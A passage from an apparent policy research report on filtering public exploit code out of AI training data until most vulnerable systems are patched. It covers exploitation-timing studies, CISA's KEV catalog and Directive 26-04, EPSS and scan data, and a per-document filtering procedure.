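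The gap between 80 days and −7 comes mainly from which vulnerabilities are counted. Mandiant's 2023 study covered vulnerabilities disclosed that year and came out in October 2024, so it could not include delays longer than about 21 months. VulnCheck counts every vulnerability for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the period, however old the vulnerability. It also includes many flaws in small products. Website-building systems, mostly WordPress plugins, account for a third of its 2026 entries. Rapid7's quarterly figures cover only serious flaws, which attackers have more reason to exploit quickly.

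Sources also time attacks differently. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, uses CVE publication as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of a vulnerability, though he conceded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex. Rapid7 (2026) measures the median time from publication to KEV listing, which fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. That figure depends on how quickly CISA lists a vulnerability as well as on how quickly attackers exploit it.

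VulnCheck's late cases may overstate how long attackers waited, because a first known attack four years after publication may only be the first one anyone recorded. A 45% rise in new CVEs between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 biases the data the other way. Recent vulnerabilities make up more of the pool that attackers choose from, which shortens the typical delay in any one period even if each vulnerability's chance of a late attack stays the same.

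It is therefore unclear how much attackers have sped up. VulnCheck found that roughly 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and its comparable figures for 2024 and 2025 were 196 and 194. AI could change this. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2* credits AI agents that build exploits with shortening time-to-exploit in 2025, but Rapid7 found AI playing an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

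### Did companies patch before the attacks began?

For each of the 52 exploited vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, a sample that leans towards famous cases, Qualys compared the date of the first known attack with the average time companies took to patch. Attackers exploited 26 of them before disclosure and three on the day of disclosure. For 46 of the 52 (88%), attacks began before the average company had patched.

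In 29 of the 46 cases where companies were slower than attackers, the attacks began on or before the day of disclosure, so companies had no time to patch. Attackers first exploited the remaining 23 of the 52 vulnerabilities later. Companies were slower than the attackers on 17 of those and faster on six. Being slower in about three-quarters of the cases they could have won is still a poor record, but it is less extreme than 88%.

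The comparison also sets the average company's patching time against the first attack anywhere in the world, even if that attack had only one victim. By Qualys' measure, a company that patches on day 40 is too late if a spy agency attacked one embassy on day 2, although the company may never have been a target.

The attacks that follow the first one matter more for the filter, and Follina is a good example. In the month before disclosure, Chinese-linked groups used it against selected targets, including Tibetan organizations. Just after disclosure, Russian military intelligence used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets. Criminal groups, including the ransomware gangs Cl0p and LockBit, used it later. Attacks on a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a workplace document-sharing system, followed a similar sequence. At least two groups exploited it before the patch and three more did afterwards,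 according to Help Net Security.

Time-to-exploit measures only when the first group in each sequence attacked. Those attackers could find or buy an unpublished exploit, so withholding public code from a language model would not have stopped them. Later groups are more likely to include people who depend on someone else's code.

### Attacks on old vulnerabilities

GreyNoise runs thousands of decoy machines on the internet and records who attacks them. Of the vulnerabilities it saw attackers exploit in 2024, 40% dated from 2020 or earlier and about 10% from 2016 or earlier, according to its *Mass Internet Exploitation Report 2025* (2025). Just over 13% were from 2024.

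The most active attacks targeted even older flaws. GreyNoise ranked the 20 kinds of activity that came from the most internet addresses in 2024. Nine have a CVE identifier in their names, and eight of those identifiers date from 2018 or earlier. The top-ranked activity targeted a 2018 flaw in home internet routers and came from 96,042 addresses.

Those figures count vulnerabilities and addresses, but the volume of traffic shows a different pattern. GreyNoise (2026) recorded nearly 3 billion malicious sessions, or connections to its decoys, between July 23 and December 31, 2025. The table shows the sessions GreyNoise tied to three groups of vulnerabilities. The daily averages are this report's calculations, and the one for React2Shell starts from its disclosure on December 3.

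| Vulnerabilities | Sessions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before 2015 | 7.3 million | 45,000 |
| Disclosed in 2023–2024 | 1.8 million | 11,000 |
| React2Shell (December 2025) | 5.93 million | 204,000 |

Attack volume doesn't fall steadily with age. It was very high for React2Shell, a new and serious flaw, low for flaws one to two years old, and higher again for flaws more than a decade old. However, most of the pre-2015 traffic targets one weakness from 1999 in the X Server, a program that displays windows on Unix-like systems. Attackers are mostly checking whether an owner has left it open to strangers, which takes little exploit code. A few busy attackers can also produce a large total, since 44.5% of the React2Shell sessions came from a single hosting provider. These sessions are attempts on decoys, and a million of them may correspond to very few real break-ins.

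The *2025 Talos Year in Review*, from Cisco's threat research group, found the same mixture of new and old. React2Shell became the most-targeted vulnerability of the year within three weeks of its disclosure, flaws from 2017 and 2021 came next, and a 12-year-old vulnerability ranked seventh. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that 32% of the most-targeted vulnerabilities were at least ten years old and nearly 40% affected devices past the end of support. Talos concludes that attackers now choose targets less by the age of a vulnerability than by how exposed and easy to exploit it is.

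Old flaws stay useful to attackers because vulnerable machines remain online and repeating an attack takes almost no effort. The router maker D-Link, for example, refuses to patch products it no longer supports, even when tens of thousands are still online. Attackers have built exploits for such devices into programs that scan the internet and take over whatever vulnerable machines they find. Because these programs already contain working exploit code, much of this traffic would continue even if AI developers left such code out of their training data.

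Attacks can also start very late, or stop and then return. One vulnerability in Mandiant's 2018–19 study dates from 2010 but was not known to be exploited until 2019. GreyNoise describes "resurgent" vulnerabilities that attackers take up again after a quiet period, often without warning. A few months without attacks is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to let the exploit code back into training data.

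### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

The case for the filter rests on the assumption that access to exploit code makes attacks more likely. If publishing the code on the open web didn't affect attacks, removing it from a model's training data probably wouldn't either.

Mandiant has studied the link between public exploit code and attacks twice. In the 2018–19 study, Metrick and colleagues listed nine vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within two days of the release of public code, three of them within one day. They thought public code probably speeds up attacks on flaws that need no user action, and that it gives more attackers access to flaws that others are already exploiting. But they concluded that public code on its own does not always make attacks faster or more likely. The nine cases cannot show whether public code has these effects, because the researchers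 picked them for their short delays and had no comparison group.

The 2023 study of 138 exploited vulnerabilities found no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin after exploit code appeared. They took much longer with a flaw in Fortinet's network equipment, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because it was hard to attack reliably. Mandiant considers an attack's difficulty and its value to the attacker better guides to timing.

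Mandiant also found no known attacks on 72% of the 2023 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, which leaves 28% that attackers did exploit. By VulnCheck's count, newly exploited vulnerabilities have not exceeded 2.7% of newly published ones in any recent half-year. The two companies use different records, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but vulnerabilities with public code seem far more likely to be exploited.

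VulnCheck's data for 2025 suggest a weaker link between exploits and attacks. The company tracked exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, according to its *Real World Exploit Report* (2026). About 422 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers had known attacks that year. Even if all 422 had a tracked exploit, that would be only 4% of the vulnerabilities with tracked exploits, compared with about 0.9% of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. Some of the tracked exploits are AI-generated code that doesn't work, and including them lowers the 4% figure.

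Neither comparison shows that the code caused the attacks. Researchers write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, and attackers want those same flaws whether or not anyone publishes code. Sometimes the attacks come first, and researchers study them to write a proof of concept. Attempted attacks on React2Shell also began before working public code appeared. A stronger study would match vulnerabilities of similar severity in similarly popular products and compare the number of attacks before and after the day code appeared for some of them, which neither Mandiant study did.

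Many attackers manage without public exploit code. VulnCheck found that about a third of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The evidence most plausibly suggests that publishing exploits has little effect on skilled attackers but helps less skilled ones follow them, mainly when the attack is simple. Filtering exploit code from training data would therefore have a modest benefit at best, and would help more against mass attacks than against targeted espionage.

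### Which attacks a filter could affect

Suppose a developer takes a snapshot of its training data on the day a vulnerability becomes public and releases the model six months later. In VulnCheck's 2026 data, half of the first known attacks came within 80 days of publication and 70% within a year. By linear interpolation, about 57% came before the model's release, so the filter might affect the other 43%. In Mandiant's 2023 data, that share is close to zero because attackers had exploited nearly all of the vulnerabilities within six months of the patch. These percentages count only first attacks, so they leave out later attackers, such as the ransomware gangs that began exploiting Follina.

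If exploit code were withheld for a fixed 99 days from publication, nearly half of the first known attacks in VulnCheck's data would come after the window had closed, when a developer could put the code into the next training snapshot. The damage should be smaller than that share suggests, because about four-fifths of affected systems would typically have the patch by then. It would be greatest for slow-to-patch network equipment, which attackers keep targeting for years.

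## Can catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities tell the filter what to remove?

Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities can only partly determine what the filter should remove. CISA's KEV catalog shows which vulnerabilities attackers have used, but it doesn't give the patch date or the share of machines still unpatched, and the rule needs both for each vulnerability. A listed vulnerability may have almost no unpatched machines left, while an unlisted one may still affect nearly every machine that ever had it.

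### How a vulnerability gets into the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a vulnerability. It must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear action for owners to take. That action is usually installing the maker's update. For products that no longer get updates, it can be taking the machine off the network, so a listing doesn't prove that a patch exists.

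CISA counts an attack as exploitation even if it fails, for example because the target was a decoy or had already been patched. It doesn't count scanning or the publication of a proof of concept. Leaving out proofs of concept is a problem for the filter, which has to find published exploit code. A vulnerability could have working public exploit code and be unpatched almost everywhere, and CISA would still leave it out of the catalog until someone reported an attack.

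The evidence comes mainly from security companies, researchers and partner governments, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog. CISA analysts also search public sources every day and leave a vulnerability out if they doubt the reports. CISA aims to list a vulnerability within 24 hours of getting good evidence, but typically updates the catalog only on weekdays during business hours, according to its *kev-data* page.

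Each entry gives the CVE identifier, the maker and product, a short description, the date CISA added it, the required action, a due date, and any known use in ransomware campaigns. No field gives the number of affected systems or the share that owners have patched. CISA sometimes edits entries later. It added a flaw in Synology storage devices on November 18, 2026, and marked it as used in ransomware campaigns five days later, according to the *KEV Change Log*, which the security news site 0dayNews compiles by checking the catalog every hour.

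CISA almost never removes entries from its catalog. Its stated policy is to remove one only if the maker's update causes more trouble than the flaw, and to restore it once the maker has fixed the update. The policy does not provide for removing an entry when owners finish patching. CISA also removed at least one entry in 2025 because the evidence of exploitation was insufficient, according to Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026). The change log shows no removals by CISA between October 21 and November 24, 2026.

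### What a listing leaves out

CISA's catalog had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, which copies CISA's data. Adding this year's disclosures to the February total gives roughly 410,000 published CVEs, so CISA lists about 0.4% of them.

Attackers have exploited more vulnerabilities than CISA's catalog lists. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, from the European vulnerability-numbering project GCVE, combines CISA's catalog with four others. In September 2026 the combined list had 3,135 vulnerabilities, and CISA's catalog included 55% of them.

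Listing can also come late. By GCVE's figures, CISA added half of its entries more than 246 days after the CVE was published, and a quarter more than 1,364 days after. These delays are long partly because CISA added many old flaws at once in the catalog's early days. Listing is probably faster now. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that 71% of the entries CISA added in 2026 up to November 27 have 2026 identifiers.

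A filter that withheld exploit code only for vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog would therefore let in code for recent flaws that CISA hadn't yet listed, including many that most owners hadn't patched. Once CISA had listed a flaw, the filter would also withhold its exploit code permanently, however few vulnerable machines remained. CISA listed Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used Java logging library, on December 10, 2021, and the filter would still be withholding its exploit code.

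The due date is a poor basis for closing the window because it is an order to US federal civilian agencies and doesn't measure patching. CISA sets it on the day of listing, when it cannot know how quickly owners will patch. Recent due dates fall three or 14 days after listing. By straight-line interpolation on the 2024–25 Qualys curve, about 78% of companies' cases were still open after three days and 57% after 14. Even agencies faced no penalty for missing deadlines under the 2021 directive, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

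### The four factors in Directive 26-04

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced its patching rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The 2021 directive had given agencies two weeks to fix most KEV entries and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. A separate 2019 directive had used severity scores to set patching rules for internet-facing systems.

Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

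- Asset exposure: can outsiders reach the machine from a public network?
- KEV status: is the vulnerability in the catalog?
- Exploit automation: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The answers give 16 combinations. The table condenses the full list in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that attackers have already broken in.

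| Vulnerability and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

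"Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Starting December 7, 2026, agencies must meet the deadlines, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for government use.

The deadlines in the table are a reason not to rely on a yes-or-no listing. Agencies have three days to fix an unlisted flaw if the machine is exposed and attackers can automate an attack that gives total control, but they have 14 days to fix many flaws that attackers are known to have used. React2Shell, which attackers could use without logging in, would probably have qualified for the three-day deadline at disclosure, two days before CISA listed it.

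*CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the directive also ends the requirement to prioritize by severity score. The filter should avoid severity scores too. Only 642 of the 1,807 vulnerabilities in the catalog on November 30 had a critical score of 9 or more, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. A filter that withheld exploit code only for critical flaws would miss nearly two-thirds of the catalog.

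### Would these factors serve the filter better?

They would help a developer judge how much damage a piece of exploit code could do, but they don't measure the share of systems still unpatched either. Exposure is also a property of each machine, not of the vulnerability, so an agency can check whether its own server faces the internet, but a developer needs to know what fraction of all affected systems do.

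The automation and impact ratings are more useful. Since public exploit code seems to matter most for simple attacks, a developer could set a lower threshold for automatable flaws that give an attacker total control. Lowering θ from 0.2 to 0.15 for those flaws would lengthen the window from 99 days to about 162 on the 2024–25 Qualys curve. Patching data would still determine when the threshold is reached.

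However, only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's ratings in June 2026, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. The directive says that CISA publishes answers to the three questions about the vulnerability itself for every CVE. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells an automated alternative that it says covers 90%. CISA's rating program is only a few years old, so the missing ratings may be mostly for older vulnerabilities, which would matter less to a filter concerned with recent ones.

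A more lasting problem is that vulnerabilities rated "not automatable" may not stay that way. FedRAMP now tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. If AI agents make that assumption correct for most flaws, the automation rating will no longer separate dangerous vulnerabilities from the rest, and the threshold will have to depend on impact alone.

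### Other lists of exploited vulnerabilities

VulnCheck's catalog also records attacks, but it grows faster than CISA's. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, while CISA added 146. Garrity writes that VulnCheck often has evidence of attacks days, months or years before CISA lists a vulnerability. He has a commercial reason to stress this, but the difference in the number of additions makes it plausible. VulnCheck offers the catalog as a community service in a machine-readable format, so a developer could easily add it to a filter.

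The EU's list is much smaller. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, marks some entries in its vulnerability database as exploited, based on reports from national response teams. On November 30, 2026, the database had 92 such entries, 20 of which were missing from CISA's catalog.

ENISA's date for an exploited vulnerability can be earlier than the day ENISA marked it as exploited, so a developer who relied on that date could overestimate how early the warning came. In 0dayNews' comparison of the 72 vulnerabilities that both ENISA and CISA list, ENISA was first on 16 and CISA on none. The comparison puts ENISA 18 days ahead of CISA on a Windows Shell flaw (CVE-2026-96951). But according to the change log, ENISA added the flaw to its exploited list on October 29, 16 days after CISA listed it.

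Shadowserver, which counted the systems vulnerable to React2Shell, also runs decoy machines and publishes a list of the vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on them. GCVE counted 1,307 on this list in September. Shadowserver ranks them by the number of internet addresses that attacks come from each day, so the list can show whether attacks are continuing, which a KEV entry can't. The list doesn't show how many real machines are vulnerable.

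These lists could all be useful after a window has closed. On November 25, 2026, CISA listed two flaws with 2023 identifiers in Danfoss controllers, which manage refrigeration in food shops, and gave agencies three days to fix them. A window of a few months would have closed long before. A new listing for an old flaw is a good reason to measure the unpatched share again before the next snapshot, though it doesn't prove that many machines are still vulnerable.

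### EPSS and NIST's likelihood metric

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, rather than recording past attacks, as 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* explains. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes scores daily for nearly all CVEs. If the model is accurate, attackers will exploit, within 30 days, about five of every 100 vulnerabilities with a score of 0.05.

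EPSS and the KEV catalog can differ without either being wrong, because the catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, while EPSS predicts use in the coming month. On November 30, 692 KEV entries had EPSS scores of at least 50%, but 167 had scores below 1%.

EPSS has much broader coverage than any list of attacks, but it forecasts exploitation only over the next 30 days, which is too short for a training filter. If a developer releases a model six months after its training data snapshot, a forecast made on the snapshot date will have expired five months before release. The score also doesn't measure patching. A flaw that nearly everyone has fixed can keep a high score if automated attacks on it continue.

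In May 2025 the US standards agency NIST proposed a related metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a vulnerability. It combines the EPSS scores from successive 30-day periods. If p₁, p₂, …, pₖ are those scores, then in simplified form

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

A vulnerability that scored 0.05 in each of six periods would have a LEV of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 0.26. This calculation treats the periods as independent, although a vulnerability that isn't attacked for five months may be one that attackers don't want. Any error in the EPSS scores also carries over into LEV. The metric is better suited to estimating how many exploited vulnerabilities a catalog has missed than to deciding what to do about a single vulnerability.

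### Counting vulnerable systems directly

Internet-wide scans come closest to measuring the share of systems still unpatched, which the rule depends on. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, and Censys, a company that sells search access to its scan results, send requests to addresses across the internet and can often tell from the replies which product and version a system is running. The unpatched share is a later count of vulnerable systems divided by the count on the day of the patch.

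The starting count is hard to get because scanners can't detect a new flaw right away. Suppose the first scan, a week after the patch, finds 200,000 vulnerable systems, and a later scan finds 40,000. The unpatched share appears to be 0.2, but if 250,000 systems were vulnerable on the day of the patch, the true share is 0.16. A late first scan therefore makes the unpatched share look too high and keeps the exploit code withheld longer than necessary, which is safer than releasing it too early.

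Other errors can make scans overcount or undercount vulnerable systems. Some makers fix a flaw without changing the version number scanners see, so patched systems can look vulnerable. Unpatched machines moved behind a firewall can look fixed. Scans also miss laptops, office programs and anything else inside a private network. For those products, a developer would have to rely on patching curves like those from Qualys.

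### What the surge in disclosures does to the catalog

The number of published vulnerabilities grew very quickly in 2026, largely because AI made them easier to find. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). FIRST had forecast 66,000 CVEs for the year, but the total passed that figure in September (DefectDojo, 2026, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*). It was above 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

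Microsoft's monthly updates show the same growth. On October 13 the company fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities, by the count in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). September's release fixed nearly 1,000, already about ten times the usual number, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). By mid-October Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 in 2026, compared with 1,261 in 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft attributes the increase to language models.

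Additions to CISA's catalog have grown slightly more slowly than disclosures. By KBY Technologies' count, CISA added 324 vulnerabilities between January 1 and November 27, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. CISA added about one vulnerability for every 300 disclosures Google counted in January, and one for every 350 in August. The monthly additions are few, and some were older flaws, so the difference may not mean much.

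Analysts can keep up a list by hand through such a surge because the work depends mainly on the number of attacks. CISA's analysts add about one vulnerability a day. Rating every new CVE for automation and impact is a much larger job, since disclosures averaged nearly 350 a day in August. CISA may also have fewer people to do it. In Mascellino's article, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs points to deep cuts in the agency's budget and workforce. Software could rate the CVEs that analysts can't get to, but a developer would first need to check its ratings against human ones.

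Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known high-risk vulnerabilities, rather than to many more zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code. Attackers may therefore have less use for code that a model learned in training, but more vulnerabilities will be attacked before a catalog lists them.

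Microsoft's October release shows why the window should open with the patch rather than a KEV listing. Attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,413 flaws, in the Windows Shell. In a snapshot frozen the next day, a filter based on the catalog would have withheld exploit code for that flaw but allowed any public code for the other 1,412, even though few owners had time to install the updates. The timed rule would have opened a window for all 1,413. The extra windows would add little work because most vulnerabilities never get public exploit code.

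### Which source could supply which input

No single source is enough to run the rule. The table matches each input to the source that fits it best.

| Input to the rule | Best source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability's identity and patch date, t | CVE record and the maker's advisory | The CVE's publication date can differ from the patch date |
| S(a) for internet-facing products | Shadowserver or Censys scans | The first count often comes late, and hidden machines look patched |
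| S(a) for products inside private networks | Qualys-style patching curves for each class of product | They cover mostly KEV flaws at companies that pay for scanning |
| Adjustments to the threshold, θ | Automation and impact ratings from CISA or VulnCheck | CISA's ratings covered under half of CVEs in June 2026 |
| Reason to measure an old flaw again | KEV catalog, VulnCheck's catalog and ENISA's list | They record attacks, sometimes years after disclosure |
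| Order in which to measure many flaws | EPSS | Its forecast covers only 30 days |
| Estimate of the attacks that catalogs miss | LEV | It carries over any errors in EPSS |

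## How would the filter decide on each document?

A developer has to apply a rule about vulnerabilities to individual documents. Software can already recognize much of the exploit code. The hardest part is matching each exploit to the vulnerability it attacks, because most published exploits don't carry a CVE identifier.

### The procedure

The developer chooses a snapshot date T and a threshold θ, then puts every document through these steps:

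1. Find candidates. Select documents that come from a known exploit archive, contain a CVE identifier, or look like security text to a classifier. Keep everything else.
2. Look for exploit code. Keep the document if it only describes a flaw, or if its code does something else, such as detecting attacks.
3. Link the code to one or more vulnerabilities. Use the CVE identifier if there is one. Otherwise, compare the code with exploits that are already linked.
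4. Look up the unpatched share, S(T − t), of each linked vulnerability, using scans or patching curves.
5. Compare each share with θ. If none is above θ, keep the document.
6. If any share is above θ, mask the exploit code when the rest of the document is worth keeping. Otherwise, remove the document.
7. Log the decision, with the document's location, a fingerprint of its text, the linked vulnerabilities and their unpatched shares. Store the original.

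Before the next snapshot, the developer repeats steps 4 to 7 for every document in the log. Any document whose vulnerabilities have all fallen to θ or below goes back into the training data.

Masking means hiding part of a document from training and keeping the rest. The developer can replace the exploit code with a placeholder, or have the training software ignore that passage when it adjusts the model's parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering token by token.

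Step 3 will leave some exploit code unlinked. A reasonable default is to withhold this code until its earliest known copy is older than the maximum window. Withholding all of it forever would exclude old, harmless exploits, while keeping all of it would let in untagged copies of recent exploits.

Filters for biology text, such as the one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), don't need anything like steps 3 to 5, because no patch makes a dangerous biology text harmless. The closest precedent for those steps is in *MiST*, where Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) tried to keep test answers out of the training data for their security models. They removed CVE records that appeared in the tests, along with code records whose fixes matched test items, and logged the identifier of each record they removed. They also screened the training data for runs of 13 words that appeared in the tests. A similar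 comparison could find untagged copies of a known exploit.

### Four invented documents

Suppose a mail server has a flaw that its maker patched 50 days before the snapshot. The unpatched share is 0.45, and θ is 0.2.

| Document | What the filter finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository with a working exploit and the CVE identifier | Exploit code, linked by identifier | Remove |
| Forum post with the same code and no identifier | Exploit code, linked by its similarity to the repository | Remove |
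| The maker's patch with its regression test | A fix, plus code that triggers the flaw | Keep the patch, mask the test |
| News report on attacks, with the CVE identifier | No exploit code | Keep |

If the unpatched share has dropped to 0.18 by the next snapshot, the repository, the forum post and the test all go back in.

A filter that removed every document containing the identifier would miss the forum post and delete the news report. The forum post is also the document the full procedure is most likely to get wrong. If the poster had rewritten the exploit in another programming language, a text comparison would probably not match it to the original.

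The regression test is harder to decide on. Programmers add it to make sure a bug doesn't come back, and for a security bug the test may have to trigger the flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long treated these tests as sensitive. According to Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle*, outsiders watch code changes to spot security patches, so developers should add the tests a few weeks after the fix ships. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* sets the delay at four weeks or more after the release, but now recommends it only for flaws that are unusually hard to identify from the patch or to trigger. The delay is often no longer worth the effort because, according to Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, AI tools can work out the cause of most flaws from the fix alone, and in many cases write a proof of concept. Masking the test is consistent with the rule and sacrifices little,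 but it probably doesn't protect much while the patch stays in the training data.

### Where exploit code sits in training data

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted the exploits in several public sources in February 2026. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 databases and checked which details each report included. The table combines the two studies, with the sizes of Packet Storm and Openwall and all the percentages for dates coming from Dang and colleagues.

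| Source | Contents | Size | CVE identifier | Publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-DB | Exploits that the public submits | 46,991 | Missing from some | 100% |
| Metasploit | Ready-made exploits for security testers | 2,628 | Missing from some | 99.3% |
| Nuclei | Templates for a vulnerability scanner | 12,644 | 3,867 different ones | No figure |
| GitHub, a code-sharing site | Repositories that name 1–10 CVEs | 19,572 | 97% name exactly one | Creation date of the repository |
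| Packet Storm | Exploits and security reports | 52,109 | Requested at submission | 26.8% |
| Openwall | Security mailing lists | 6,972 | Not required | 3.1% |

This table makes GitHub look better than it should, because Akhoundali and colleagues found these repositories by searching for CVE identifiers and so missed exploit repositories without one. Across all 13 databases, only 18.5% of the reports that Dang and colleagues collected had an identifier. The share may be higher for exploit code, since more than half of the reports come from two general bug trackers, where many entries may never have qualified for a CVE.

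Most exploits appeared on Exploit-DB between 2006 and 2010, but GitHub has been the leading source since 2018. Exploit-DB also has reviewers who can verify a submission, while GitHub has no mechanism to guarantee that published code is valid, as Kita, Gempei and colleagues point out in *Prioritization of Exploit Codes on GitHub for Better Vulnerability Triage*.

Write-ups are harder to cover than archives. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records, marks some of its links as leading to exploits. Dang and colleagues found that these links point to 3,329 web domains. The 19 most common sources account for 75% of the links, so a list of known sites would cover most of them, but the developer would need a classifier for the rest. Nearly a third of the reports also contain no program, only an input to paste or steps to follow by hand, which a detector trained only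 on code would miss.

### How many public exploits are real?

The studies give very different answers, largely because they count different things.

| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Akhoundali and colleagues | 200 GitHub repositories | 2 had a mistyped CVE identifier and 3 held suspicious code |
| Robin The | 150 GitHub repositories | 20 held no proof of concept |
| VulnCheck | New GitHub exploit repositories in 2026 | About 55% rejected |

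Akhoundali and colleagues put the noise in their sample at 1%, but they counted any repository about the CVE it named as valid, even if it held a scanner, a patching tool or no working code. Such a repository would be a false alarm for the filter. Robin The (2026), in *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, looked for actual proof-of-concept code. His sample dates from 2024 and isn't representative of GitHub as a whole, because it had equal numbers of repositories from ten programming languages.

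VulnCheck's figure is the most recent and the strictest. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company's researchers accepted about 51% of GitHub exploit repositories in the past couple of years and about 45% in 2026. The most common reason for rejection was a lack of exploit code, often because the repository held just an AI-written summary. The second most common was that the exploit was a fake written by AI. VulnCheck also rejects copies of other repositories, so some of the 55% rejected in 2026 may contain working code. The company sells checked exploit data, so it has a commercial reason to stress how bad unchecked data are.

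A small share of the repositories contain code that attacks whoever runs it. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *SecurePoC*, estimated that 2.5% of 20,423 unique repositories were probably malicious, close to the 1.9% reported in *Beyond the Surface* (2022).

The filter should withhold anything that looks like exploit code for a widely unpatched flaw. The developer doesn't need to find out whether each exploit works, and couldn't at this scale. When Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from published reports, the researchers succeeded with only 42 using the reports alone. Even vulnerabilities that came with a program to run took about three hours each on average. Withholding a fake exploit doesn't hurt the training data, but the developer should check for fakes before re-admitting documents, because a patch doesn't make a fake any more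 useful.

### How much material would the filter face?

Two projects that collect security text for model training give an idea of the volume. *RedSage* ran its classifier over 24.5 billion web documents and flagged about 125 million, or 0.5%. *CyberSecurity-100B*, the WhitzardAgent Team's 2026 dataset, started from 88.2 billion documents, and a first keyword search kept about 176 million, or 0.2%. After these were scored for relevance and quality, the final dataset had about 4.4 billion English tokens, although its name suggests 100 billion.

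Both projects gather what a filter would look for, so a developer could reuse their methods. *CyberSecurity-100B* labels exploit code separately from patches, which is most of what step 2 requires. But a developer who filters a web crawl and then adds a ready-made security dataset like these may put the same exploits back in, so the filter has to cover every source of training data.

The filter would withhold far fewer documents than it searches. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, according to CIO Dive. If they appeared evenly over the year and each had a 99-day window, about 3,900 would be inside their windows on any given day. El Yadmani and colleagues found about 4.5 copies of each unique GitHub repository, which would make nearly 18,000 documents. VulnCheck's reviewers were working through exploits about 40% faster in 2026, so a current estimate would be around 25,000.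 These figures are rough, because a web crawl may hold fewer copies than GitHub does and slowly patched products have much longer windows.

Exploits would make up about one document in a million in a collection the size of the one *RedSage* searched. A classifier can't find something so rare without help. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, it would remove about 2.4 million harmless documents to catch 25,000 exploits. Step 3 prevents most of this damage, because a harmless document would also have to match a particular unpatched vulnerability to be removed.

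### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of withheld documents that the filter was right to withhold. Recall is the share of documents it should have withheld that it did withhold.

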